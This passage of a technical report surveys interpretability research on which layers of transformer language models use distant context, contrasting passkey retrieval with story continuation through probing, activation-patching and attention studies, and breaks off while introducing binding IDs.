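# Middle or late layers: where language models hold long-context information, and how the answer depends on the task

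## The question, the two kinds of task, and the proposed division of labour

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word, or sometimes a single digit. Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and turns the output of the last layer into a prediction. Current models accept inputs as long as a novel, so the next token may depend on something a hundred thousand tokens back. The model has to use that earlier material somewhere in the stack.

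Researchers have not settled which layers of a language model hold long-context information, or whether the answer depends on the task. One guess is that the middle layers hold meaning, which a model needs to continue a story, while the late layers retrieve exact strings, such as a number it has to repeat. The answer matters to engineers because a layer that never uses distant text doesn't need to keep it in memory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats network depth as an emerging dimension for organizing a model's memory.

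Models have different numbers of layers, so this report compares layers by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. "Middle" here means a relative depth of about one third to two thirds, and "late" means above two thirds. In a 32-layer model, the middle layers are roughly 11 to 21.

### How a transformer moves information between tokens

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds the outputs of its attention and its feed-forward network to that vector. The running total for one token at one layer is its hidden state, also called the residual stream. The feed-forward network processes each token separately. Only attention brings in information from other tokens, so every use of distant text depends on attention in some layer.

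Attention works by matching queries to keys. Learned matrices turn the hidden state of token i, as it enters the layer, into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a vector of length d. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas. The score between tokens i and j is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₜ exp(sᵢₜ), and token i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A causal mask limits both sums to tokens up to and including i, so information only flows forward through the text. A token's key therefore affects how much weight later tokens give it, and its value is the information they receive in proportion to that weight. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Mistral-7B,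 a small open model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads.

Later tokens can't change an earlier token's keys and values, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. This cache is separate from the hidden state and much larger. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, *CoMem* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of one hidden state as 8 KiB per token and that of the whole cache as 144 KiB per token, or 4 KiB for each layer. Given every token's hidden state at one layer, the model can recompute the cache entries of all the layers above.

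At layer l, attention uses entries computed from the source tokens' states as they entered that layer, after l − 1 layers of processing. The information it retrieves becomes part of the later token's state as that state leaves layer l. A report that a model "holds the passkey in layer 18" could therefore refer to the source position, where the number appeared in the document, or to the reading position, usually the last token, where the model is about to answer. The states at these positions are different vectors, and the positions may be fifty thousand tokens apart.

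### Four senses of "held"

Even with the position fixed, "held" has at least four meanings, and papers tend to pick one without remarking on it.

Information is decodable from a model's hidden states if a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from those states, succeeds on new examples. The model may not use that information, however. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) describes models that answer wrongly even though a probe can locate the right item from their states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes recover the correct value when the model answers wrongly, and that activation patching (replacing a state with one from another run) traces the failure to late components.

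Information can also be written in the cache. Taken literally, this sense doesn't help locate information, because every layer writes an entry for every token. But the form of the entry changes with depth. In early layers it reflects little more than which token it is, while in later layers it reflects what the token means in context.

Being read by attention is a narrower condition, which researchers test by recording which heads, in which layers, give weight to the source tokens. Raw weight is misleading, though, because a layer can attend heavily to distant tokens and retrieve nothing useful. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on four novels and found that 60 percent of the weight went to "sink" tokens, such as the marker that opens the text. A head puts its weight on these tokens when it has nothing to contribute.

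The last sense is needed for the output. A researcher damages or blocks something and checks whether the answer changes. This comes closest to what most people mean by the question, but it has its own trap, since a layer may be indispensable for handling any text at all. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) makes that caveat about its own passkey test, in which it disabled one layer's memory component at a time. (Mamba is not a transformer and has no KV cache, so its layer numbers do not carry over.)

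A token can be needed without holding the information. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B repeat a name from a short prompt. When they stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model often produced a different form of it, such as "George" for "Orwell", and in two of their five prompt templates it frequently lost the name. When they instead let the surrounding words attend to the name and hid only the name from the last token, almost every answer was wrong. The surrounding words were directing attention to the name but generally did not contain it.

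An example shows how much the four senses can differ. Suppose a 32-layer model processed the passkey 48213, one token per digit, about 20,000 tokens ago and now has to produce the "4". Also suppose that the attention heads that retrieve it are in layers 16 to 20. These numbers are invented, but the choice of layers is realistic because Oskin found that attention to a distant planted number peaked at layer 15 in Mistral-7B.

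| Sense of "held" | At the source digits | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable from a state | Layers 1 to 32; the digit's own vector gives it away at once | From about layer 16 or 17 upward |
| Written in the cache | Layers 1 to 32 | No passkey content before the read |
| Read by attention | Entries in layers 16 to 20 | Queries in layers 16 to 20 |
| Needed for the output | States up to layer 19, which feed the entry at layer 20; later ones are idle | Lower layers to build the query, 16 to 20 to read, some higher ones to turn the result into a prediction |

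Different methods give different, equally valid answers about which layers hold the "4". A probe on the digits would give layer 1, while a probe on the last token would give layer 17 and up. Recording attention would point to layers 16 to 20, and disabling whole layers might point to nearly the entire stack. For the "8", the model has a new clue, since it can use whatever followed a 4 earlier in the text, so even the digits of a single passkey need not all come through the same layers.

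A third position, the question itself, may also matter. Oskin planted a code among three similar ones and controlled which tokens of the question could attend to it. Mistral-7B retrieved the code every time when all tokens from the question's key word onward could attend to it. Success fell to about half when the key word was blocked and only the last few tokens before the answer could attend to the code, and to a quarter when only the last token could. Some of the retrieval happens while the model is still processing the question, so a study that examines only the last token will miss it.

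### Passkey retrieval

The passkey test asks a model to repeat a random number hidden in long irrelevant text. A prompt looks something like this:

> The lake was calm. The wind was cold. Nobody came to the door. [thousands of lines like these] The passkey is 48213. Keep it in mind. [thousands more] What is the passkey? The passkey is

The correct continuation is 48213. The experimenter can lengthen the filler or move the key sentence. Researchers usually credit the test to Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), and many later tests are based on it, often under the name "needle in a haystack".

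The variants differ more than their shared name suggests. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) uses a version from RULER, a public suite of long-context tests, in which a seven-digit number has a random two-word label. The model may generate up to 128 tokens, and its answer is counted as correct if the number appears anywhere in them. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model must return all five correct digits and no others. *ILRe* (2025) hides several labelled keys of varying length in essays by the programmer Paul Graham, which are a more natural background than a few repeated sentences.

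If a document contains one passkey, the model can succeed by finding the only strange number in it. With several passkeys, the model must also represent which number goes with which label. The test then partly measures binding, which the conjecture assigns to the middle layers.

### Continuing a story

In narrative continuation, the model is given the first part of a book and has to predict or write what comes next. Suppose a woman gives away her house key in chapter three and arrives home in the rain in chapter twenty. At some point in the next paragraph, the fact that she gave away the key should make some words more likely and others less likely.

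Researchers score this in two ways. They can compute the model's prediction loss on the real next page, or they can let the model write freely and have people or another model judge the result. The prediction loss is the average of −log p over the page's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The distant-context gain is the loss with only recent text available minus the loss with all the text available, so it measures how much the distant text improves prediction.

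That gain can be very small, because most of what helps predict the next token is in nearby text. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, observe that a model restricted to the current chunk usually keeps a low perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but loses long-range information. In Oskin's census, about half of the attention that did not go to sinks stayed within 64 tokens, and 18 percent went to content words further back than that. Losing distant text harms retrieval much more. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 69.9 with full attention and 14.8 with only the most recent 8,000 tokens.

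### What else differs between the two tasks

The most obvious difference between the two kinds of task is that one depends on meaning and the other on exactness. But they also differ in several other ways, any of which could produce a difference between layers on its own.

A passkey prompt ends in an explicit question that specifies what to retrieve. A story has no such question, so the model must first infer from the scene that a key matters, which may take additional layers. The passkey question also repeats a word from the source sentence, and this is decisive at long range. Oskin planted items that a question could either name or describe. Questions that used the item's own word succeeded about nine times in ten at 32,000 tokens on Mistral-7B and at 128,000 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In every model he measured, descriptions that shared no content word with the source worked at a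 thousand tokens but almost never at those longer distances. If this holds more widely, such models may be unable to do some of what readers would call remembering the plot over long stretches, unless the story repeats words from the earlier passage.

The two tasks also differ in how many answers are acceptable. The passkey task has one correct string, while many next paragraphs could be good in a story, and the author's is only one sample from them. Loss on the author's paragraph is therefore a noisy measure of whether the model used the plot.

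The scoring method can change which layers appear to matter, and this is probably the most underrated problem. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on the same general-knowledge benchmark. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they scored the probabilities the models gave to candidate answers, but the middle and deep layers mattered too when they scored generated answers. Passkey tests mostly score generated text and story tests mostly score probabilities, so comparing them without accounting for this would show a layer difference even if models used distant text in the same way for both.

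The scores also differ in sensitivity. In another experiment, Oskin discarded more and more of the numbers in each distant key. At the harshest setting, Mistral-7B got 14 of 16 codes right, down from all 16, while the loss on the text changed by less than a thousandth of a nat. Two lost codes are weak evidence, but they fit the general pattern that average loss barely changes when long-range access is damaged.

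Stories also involve exact copying. In the novels of that census, the most useful distant reads were literal repeats. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach" because an earlier sentence of the same scene had contained "to tell the coach". Names, places and pet phrases recur throughout fiction, so a good share of the gain from a story's distant context may come from retrieving strings. This also makes the two kinds of task harder to separate.

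Even so, the distinction is real. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to program code, separating lexical recall (reproducing code verbatim) from semantic recall (understanding what the code does). The best of the ten models tested reproduced code almost perfectly wherever it appeared, but were much worse at semantic recall when the code was in the middle of a long input.

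### The middle of the document is not the middle of the network

That last result concerns position in the text, which is easy to confuse with depth in the model's layers. In *Lost in the Middle*, the standard reference, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was high when the answer was near the beginning or the end and low in between. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's lowest accuracy was below the 56.1 percent it reached with no documents.

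The next experiment removed natural language and had models look up random identifiers in lists of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every list length and position, but several other models again did worst in the middle of the list. Placing the query before the list as well as after it nearly eliminated this weakness, but the same change hardly helped on the document task. All these models date from 2023, and the middle-position weakness in verbatim lookup has clearly faded since, as the results on code show.

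"Lost in the middle" refers to the middle of the input, not the middle layers, but position and layer can interact. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* found that probes needed more layers to locate an item in the middle of the input than one at the start. An experimenter who compares a passkey task, with the passkey always halfway through the filler, to a story task, with the crucial event in chapter one, could mistake an effect of document position for an effect of the task.

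### The conjecture, and where it comes from

The conjecture is that middle layers bind meaning from distant text, while late layers extract exact strings from it. If so, story continuation should depend mainly on the middle layers and passkey retrieval on the late ones. No one seems to have published the conjecture in full. It is best treated as a combination of separate findings, most of them from studies that used short prompts and had other purposes.

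The proposed division of labour rests partly on the standard account of what layers do. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) summarizes that account as early layers encoding surface form and syntax, middle layers encoding semantic content, and late layers specializing in predicting the output. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives nearly the same account, and reports that across five models the best depth for a probe lay between 56 and 70 percent. But that probe judged whether an answer was correct, which didn't involve retrieving distant information, and the range includes both middle and late layers. The claim that late layers fetch exact strings from far away goes beyond the standard account, which says only that they prepare the output.

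*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to that step. It reports two sets of copying heads in four models of around seven billion parameters. One set copies whole concepts, and disabling it hurt translation and synonym tasks. The other copies single tokens, and disabling it broke the copying of nonsense strings. When asked to repeat a sentence verbatim, a model without these token heads paraphrased it. The concept heads clustered in what the paper calls mid-early layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more likely to appear late. This matches the conjecture on a small scale, with meaning in lower layers and exact wording in higher ones. However, the prompts were word lists and single sentences, and finding that the token heads are more scattered is weaker evidence than finding that they are late.

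Two further results lend some support. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that layers 25 to 35, which it counts as the middle of its model, had the strongest influence on the content of the next paragraph. He and colleagues located the copying of exact names in two groups of layers in the second half of Qwen3-8B, one around layer 20 and one near the end. However, layer 20 of 36 is only 56 percent of the way through the model, so the first group is in the middle rather than late.

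At least one paper, *S³-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), states the opposite mapping. It builds a search index from a model's internal features and varies which layers supply them. It concludes that shallow layers act like keyword search and that narrative synthesis needs deeper ones, which places exact matching in earlier layers than meaning. The results are weak evidence either way. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.56 with layer 0 alone, 14.67 with a second layer added, and 16.53 with all four. The experiment also tested which layers make a good index, which is a different question from which layers the model itself uses to read its context.

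### What the rival accounts predict

The conjecture's distinctive prediction is that the difference between layers itself differs between tasks, which is called a layer-by-task interaction. Suppose an experimenter hides distant text from the middle layers only, then from the late layers only. Let M be the damage from hiding it from the middle layers and T the damage from hiding it from the late layers, each as a share of the damage from hiding it from all layers, so that accuracy and nats are on one scale. Under the conjecture, T − M is larger for the passkey than for the story. Finding that late layers matter for passkeys tests this only if the same experiment has been done with stories in the same model.

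There are four other accounts. In the gather-first account, the lower and middle layers collect material from earlier tokens and the upper layers consolidate it, whatever the task. In the second, the model first works out from the request what to look for and then retrieves it, as in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), where the last token carries binding information in one run of layers and the retrieved answer in the layers above. In the third, layers are the wrong unit of analysis because a few specialized heads retrieve the information. *DySCO* (2026) reports that these retrieval heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is producing, make up under 5 percent of all heads. In the fourth, no pattern holds from one model to the next.

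| Account | Passkey retrieval | Story continuation | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle binds, late extracts | Hiding distant text from late layers hurts most | Hiding it from middle layers hurts most | An interaction with the same sign in several models |
| Gather first, consolidate later | Late layers can lose distant text at little cost | The same | No interaction; both tasks survive late blocking |
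| Process the request, then retrieve | Retrieval begins once the question has taken shape | Later or more diffuse, since nothing states the request | Adding an explicit question to the story shifts its layers toward the passkey's |
| A few heads | Disabling a handful of heads ruins it; the rest of their layers hardly matter | Depends on whether the story calls on the same heads | Matching damage from heads alone and from their whole layers |
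| No stable pattern | The peak moves with the model and the scoring | The same | An interaction that changes sign between models |

These accounts can overlap. If a model's retrieval heads happened to be in its late layers, the conjecture would look right for passkeys in that model, even though the real explanation was the heads. Oskin examined both kinds of text in one network, which is rare. In Mistral-7B, the 13 heads that most reliably did useful distant reading in novels were all in layers 15 to 22, and attention to a distant planted number peaked in the same layers. That counts against a division by task, at least in that model, though he did not check whether the same heads were involved.

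The case for no stable pattern also has evidence behind it. *The Key Handoff* (2026) tested a range of models on one binding task, swapping the last token's state at each depth. The effect peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 36 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B. The difference between these peaks, halfway up one model and three quarters of the way up the other, is as large as the gap between "middle" and "late" that the conjecture relies on.

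## What can be decoded from each layer

Decodability is the weakest sense of "held" but the easiest to test at every layer, because a probe needs only saved hidden states and a label for each one. Researchers have used probes to show in fair detail which layers meaning can be decoded from. They know much less about exact strings, partly because the main long-context probing study decoded an item's position in the input, not its content.

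### Training one probe per layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layer a model has located the answer in a list of 100 items. She runs the model on many prompts that ask about different items. For each prompt, she saves the last token's hidden state at every layer and labels it with the correct item's position in the list, from 1 to 100.

She then trains a separate classifier, called a linear probe, for each layer. Given a state x, the probe computes a score w_c·x + b_c for every class c (here, every place in the list), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average −log p of the correct class. The language model doesn't change. Finally, she tests each probe on prompts it was not trained on.

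If the probe for layer 3 scores 1 percent, which is what guessing would give, and the probe for layer 13 scores 99 percent, the item's position has become readable from the last token's state somewhere between those layers. Probes for higher layers will often score well too, because each layer adds to the state and keeps most of what was already there. The layer where accuracy first rises is therefore more informative than the high scores after it. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information might be absent or present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

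Probes must be tested on new examples. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a probe to predict the size of a number from 4,096-dimensional states, but he had only 26 numbers. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels. His probe fitted perfectly at every layer, so he could not use the fit to determine which layers represented size best.

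### Locating an item in a long input

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* applied this procedure to the two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*: looking up a random identifier among 100 key-value pairs and answering a question from 30 documents. The main models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, and the third was a Gemma model. The training and test prompts shared no pairs or documents.

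On the key-value task, probe accuracy rose steadily and was perfect by layer 13, about 40 percent of the way through the model. On the document task, accuracy was highest when the relevant document was at the start or end of the input. When it was in the middle, accuracy peaked in a later layer and then fell.

The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers at every target position. On the key-value task, the best probe was almost perfect even on prompts where the model gave the wrong value or answered that the key was not in the list. The researchers call this "know but don't tell". The comparison somewhat favours the probe, though, because the probe is trained on labelled examples and only has to choose one of 100 positions, while the model has to reproduce a long random identifier. A model could find the right pair and still miscopy the value, and the researchers accept that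 locating information and being able to cite it are different abilities.

They then tested inputs of 35 to 50 documents and found that the later the layer at which the probe's accuracy peaked for a given document position, the less often the model answered correctly. They conclude that locating the document in an earlier layer helps the model answer. That may be right, but the document's position could also cause both the late peak and the wrong answers.

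Key-value lookup is similar to passkey retrieval, so these results narrow the conjecture. The item's place is already decodable by the lower part of the middle layers, so if late layers have a special role in exact retrieval, it is probably not finding the item. They could still be copying it, but the probes can't test this because they were trained to predict the pair's place in the list, not its value.

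### Single objects, relations and analogies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, used probes to look for meaning, mostly in very short texts. From the simplest texts, phrases like "An apple", the probe predicted whether the object was edible or had some other common feature. From pairs, the next simplest, it predicted whether two things are related, such as a church and an organ, or how likely an object is to be found in a place, such as a tractor on a farm.

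Analogies were the hardest case. "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid, while "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg" is not. Each half of the invalid version still contains a related pair, so the probe can tell the two versions apart only if the state reflects a comparison between the halves.

| Model | What the probe predicted | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
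| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Features of one object | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Relation between two items | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Validity of an analogy | 10–15 | 36–54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | Relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 15–20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 31–41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Relations and analogies, read after 100 words of filler | about 33–35 | 41–44% |

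In the smaller model, more complex meaning appears in deeper layers, up to the middle of the model. This fits the first half of the conjecture, although a relation between two words is not quite the same as binding. A model can represent that churches are associated with organs without representing which character in a novel plays one.

In an experiment more relevant to long context, Bogdan next added the same filler, about 100 words long, after the target phrase in every example and trained the probes on the state of the filler's last word. The probes still did better than chance, but the best layers were consistently deeper than before, even for features of a single object. Putting the filler before the target phrase made almost no difference, so the distance between the phrase and the token he examined mattered, not the length of the text.

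The layer where information is clearest depends on the token position a researcher examines as well as on the kind of information. An object's edibility is clearest in early layers at the object itself and in deeper layers 100 words later, even though the information is no more abstract. Bogdan suggests that deeper layers compress information from earlier text, whether or not that information is relevant. Comparisons between tasks therefore have to match how far back the information is, as well as its position in the document. Otherwise, a passkey 20,000 tokens back might appear in deeper layers than a plot event 200 tokens back only because it is farther away.

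In the 80-layer model, but not the smaller one, probes for relations and analogies improved, got worse, and then improved again across the layers. This pattern was clearest when Bogdan trained the probes on what the attention and feed-forward networks added to the state. Probes for the phrases buried under filler improved in the layers where the others got worse, and did best near the others' second peak.

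He offers two explanations, which he calls speculative. The model might have two hierarchies, one that processes phrases and sentences and another that uses the results to represent the wider text. Or the dip might occur because the model is using the wider text to revise its first interpretation of the phrase. The double peak also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a differently designed model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks.

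Between layers 40 and 70 of the large model, the amount of decodable information in the attention output rose and fell from one layer to the next, and mostly the same layers were high or low across experiments. A study that compares one "middle" layer with one "late" layer could therefore get a different answer if both choices moved up by one layer.

### Whether early layers process only nearby text

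If distant information tends to appear in deeper layers, early layers may work mostly on nearby text. Researchers tested this without a probe by running each of a set of passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through a model twice, once in full and once cut down to the last few tokens. They subtracted the average state over all tokens, because the part that every token shares would otherwise make any two states look alike. They then compared the final token's two states at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

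With five tokens kept, the two states were most similar in the early layers. The similarity fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers, then levelled off, with a small rise at the end. It was below 1 even in the early layers, so the missing text already had some effect there, though the effect varied a lot by token. With ten tokens kept, the states of ordinary words and word fragments had hardly changed after the first layer, while those of punctuation marks had changed considerably. The researchers concluded that early layers specialize loosely in local text.

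A critic objected that the graph did not show this. The curves for five and ten tokens were nearly parallel, and both fell most steeply in the early layers. The critic argued that if removing everything beyond ten tokens changes the early layers most, much of the longer-range attention must happen there. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens back are both short range, usually within the same sentence. The researcher said the claim was only that early layers attend less to text 100 tokens back, which is consistent with parallel curves. The critic then asked why the graph did not include longer cut-offs.

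The critic's argument is stronger on long context. Cutting a passage to ten tokens removes the previous sentence along with everything before it, so the experiment can't distinguish layers that use the last paragraph from layers that use the last chapter.

### Evidence that middle layers integrate context

In *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) tested contexts of up to 640 words. They used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and gave the same text to five models with one to two billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear model to predict brain activity from the hidden states. The middle layers gave the best predictions at every context length above one word, and their predictions kept improving as the context grew.

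The researchers also compared states computed from 5 words of context with states computed from 640. In the middle layers, the long-context states explained the largest share of brain activity that the short-context states could not. In the late layers, the short-context states explained an unusually large share that the long-context states could not. The researchers infer that late layers lose some local detail when the input is long. This is slightly at odds with the idea that late layers specialize in exact wording, though the analysis only covers detail that helps predict brain activity.

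This is weak evidence about how a model uses its text. A layer scores well here if it resembles a reader's brain, but a layer could depend heavily on distant text without that resemblance. Late layers have to prepare the next token, which may make them less brain-like regardless of what they retrieve. The effects were also small, with average correlations between about 0.04 and 0.08. Two of the five models were not pure transformers.

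In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured context integration inside the model. They took cases where a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one, and traced the difference between the two tokens' scores backwards through the layers, dividing it among the hidden states that contributed to it. At each layer, they split the last token's share into a part from other tokens in the context, a part from the marker that opens the text, and a remainder they call self bias.

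In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, self bias made up about 73 percent of the total in the early layers, excluding the opening marker. In the middle layers (9 to 18), the context's share rose to about 51 percent, and Tan and colleagues conclude that context integration peaks there. But the context's share was almost the same in the late layers, so the result is better read as a contrast between the early layers and all later ones. The context's contribution also changed most sharply around layers 23 and 24, which are late layers.

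The sample was also small and unusual. It consisted of 23 failures that a simpler analysis had not explained, from benchmarks whose prompts averaged 54 to 169 tokens. The study collected failures on agent tasks with prompts of around 12,000 tokens, but this part of the analysis didn't include them.

### Features that respond to stories

Unlike these experiments, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looked for something specific to narrative. It studied GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using passages rated for how strongly each one featured characters, a sequence of events and an imaginable world. A passage's narrativity is the average of its three ratings.

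They then searched every layer for attention heads, neurons and features that were more active the more narrative a passage was. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a learned set of thousands. They removed a feature by subtracting its direction from the hidden state in proportion to how active the feature was.

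Removing all the narrative features together raised prediction loss more on passages with higher narrativity. The rank correlation between narrativity and the increase in loss was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and about the same in the other two models, compared with roughly zero for removing random features. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the damage, which is clearer from other tests. Removing the narrative features lowered Llama's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story by 7.1 points from 85.0, while removing random features lowered it by 0.7 points. Removing the narrative features lowered accuracy on elementary science questions by only half a point.

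This goes further than decoding, since the researchers removed features from the model and its output got worse. But they removed the features from all layers at once, so the result doesn't show whether the damage came from the middle layers, the late layers or both.

The features may also have little to do with remembering a plot. The passages had a median length of 104 words, so they contained little distant text to use. A model can detect that a text is a story without retaining what happened three chapters earlier, and some of the strongest features seem to track punctuation and sentence endings. Removing the narrative attention heads had much weaker effects than removing the features or neurons. Because attention heads bring in information from other tokens, this may mean that the study mostly found sensitivity to genre, although Liu and colleagues warn that their selection method could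 favour some kinds of component over others.

### Decodable but not used

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Information that an early layer used can remain readable long after the model has stopped using it. The state may also contain information that happens to correlate with the label, or that will only be useful to later tokens. A more powerful decoder, such as a network trained to read a frozen cache, recovers more information but makes this problem worse, because it may perform computation that the model never does.

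Cacioli placed numbers from 1 to 1,000 in simple sentences and measured the distances between their hidden states. In both of his main models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the distances followed a logarithmic scale, so that 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. The pattern was strongest in the later layers. Someone looking only at the hidden states would naturally conclude that the model compares quantities in those layers.

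He then tested that by shifting the hidden state along the direction that tracked a number's size while the model judged which of two quantities was larger. He measured how much the judgement changed and, as a control, did the same with shifts in ten random directions. In early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, shifting along the size direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random shift. In later layers it had only 1.2 times the effect, so the model hardly seemed to use size information in the layers that represented it most clearly.

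Similarly, both models represented durations and distances on a logarithmic scale but did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was greater. The intervention only moved states along a single straight direction, so the later layers might still use size in some other form that it left intact.

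## Exchanging activations in retrieval and binding tasks

Researchers can get around that limitation by replacing the whole hidden state instead of shifting it along one direction. This method, activation patching, uses two inputs, a source and a target:

1. Run the model on the source and save one token's hidden state at layer L.
2. Run the model on the target. At layer L, overwrite the corresponding token's state with the saved one.
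3. Let the remaining layers run normally and record the answer.
4. Repeat for every layer.

If the model now gives the source's answer, the saved state contained whatever determined that answer, and the later layers used it. A probe can't show that later layers use the information. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the state may not have contained anything relevant yet, or the later layers may have retrieved the target's information again from other tokens.

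Patching a token's state at layer L transfers everything the layers up to L contributed to it. The result shows by which layer the information had arrived, but not which layer added it. To identify that layer, researchers patch only the output of a single attention or feed-forward sublayer. They patch the last token to test the reading position and tokens in the document to test the source position.

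### Moving a question from one story to another

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, patched the last token of the prompt. They built ORION, a collection of 15 retrieval tasks, and used it to test 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the story.

Suppose the source is a story about Alice in London that ends by asking for the city, and the target is a story about Bob in Paris that ends by asking for the main character. Without patching, the model answers "London" to the source and "Bob" to the target. After patching, it might also answer "Paris", which combines the source's question with the target's story. That answer makes sense only if the saved state contained the question but not yet its answer.

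In Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, all three answers appeared, each at a different depth:

| Layer patched | Relative depth | Answer in the example | What the last token's state contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13 | Under 41% | Bob | Nothing yet that changed the answer |
| 15–16 | 47–50% | Paris | The question, without its answer |
| Above 27 | Over 84% | London | The answer itself |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. They tested how general it was on the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was normally right more than 70 percent of the time. In 98 of these, the patched model gave the mixed answer at least 70 percent of the probability it normally gave the correct token, and in 56 it gave more than 90 percent.

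These figures are for the best layer in each combination, so they show that a layer where request-patching works almost always exists, but its depth may vary. On one version of the story questions, request-patching worked between about 40 and 80 percent of the way through the models. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the best layer was between 39 and 43 on every task.

The saved state seems to represent the question's meaning rather than its wording. Request-patching still worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. It also countered prompt injection, in which planted text distracts a model from its question. On Pythia-12b, one injected text reduced accuracy to 15.5 percent, and patching in the last token's state from a single clean prompt raised it to 97.5 percent.

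### What request-patching shows about depth

Variengien and Winsor conclude that middle layers process the request and late layers retrieve the answer from the context. This resembles the conjecture, except that the middle layers process the request rather than the meaning of the story. Their results also cover only the last token, so they don't show where the model represents Bob, Paris or the connection between them.

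In Pythia-2.8b, the accuracy of the mixed answer jumped from chance to the model's normal level between layers 14 and 15. A single layer probably can't compute what a question means, so Variengien and Winsor suspect that most of this computation happens at earlier tokens of the question and that attention then copies the result to the last token. In a post about the study, Variengien warns against treating the boundary layers as places where a specific computation happens. He describes the best layer as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

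In Pythia-2.8b, retrieval takes place in both the middle and late layers as this report defines them, so "late" only partly describes it. It starts about halfway up the model and has mostly finished by layer 27.

One ORION task closely resembles passkey retrieval. The prompt lists pairs of random strings, such as "etmNX:TzgIS", then repeats the first half of one pair, and the model must supply the second half. In most of the models, the layers where request-patching worked best were earlier for this kind of task than for the others, including the story questions. One might expect the opposite if exact strings depended on later layers than meaning does.

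This is not strong evidence against the conjecture, because the best layer shows when the request is ready, not when retrieval ends, and a string is a simpler request than a question about a story. Request-patching also seemed absent from the random-string task in large models, and Llama 2 70B used the same narrow range of layers for string tasks as for the other tasks.

The neat division also disappears at the level of individual components. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as "Cusco". Retrieval happened at a similar depth across prompts, but the components that carried it out varied.

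### Labels that bind

A story with one city and one main character hardly tests binding, because the word "city" is enough to identify the answer. Feng and Steinhardt used prompts that do require binding in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is where Bob lives.

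They proposed that the model gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the states of both members. If e is the kth name and a is the kth country, their states are:

- name: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

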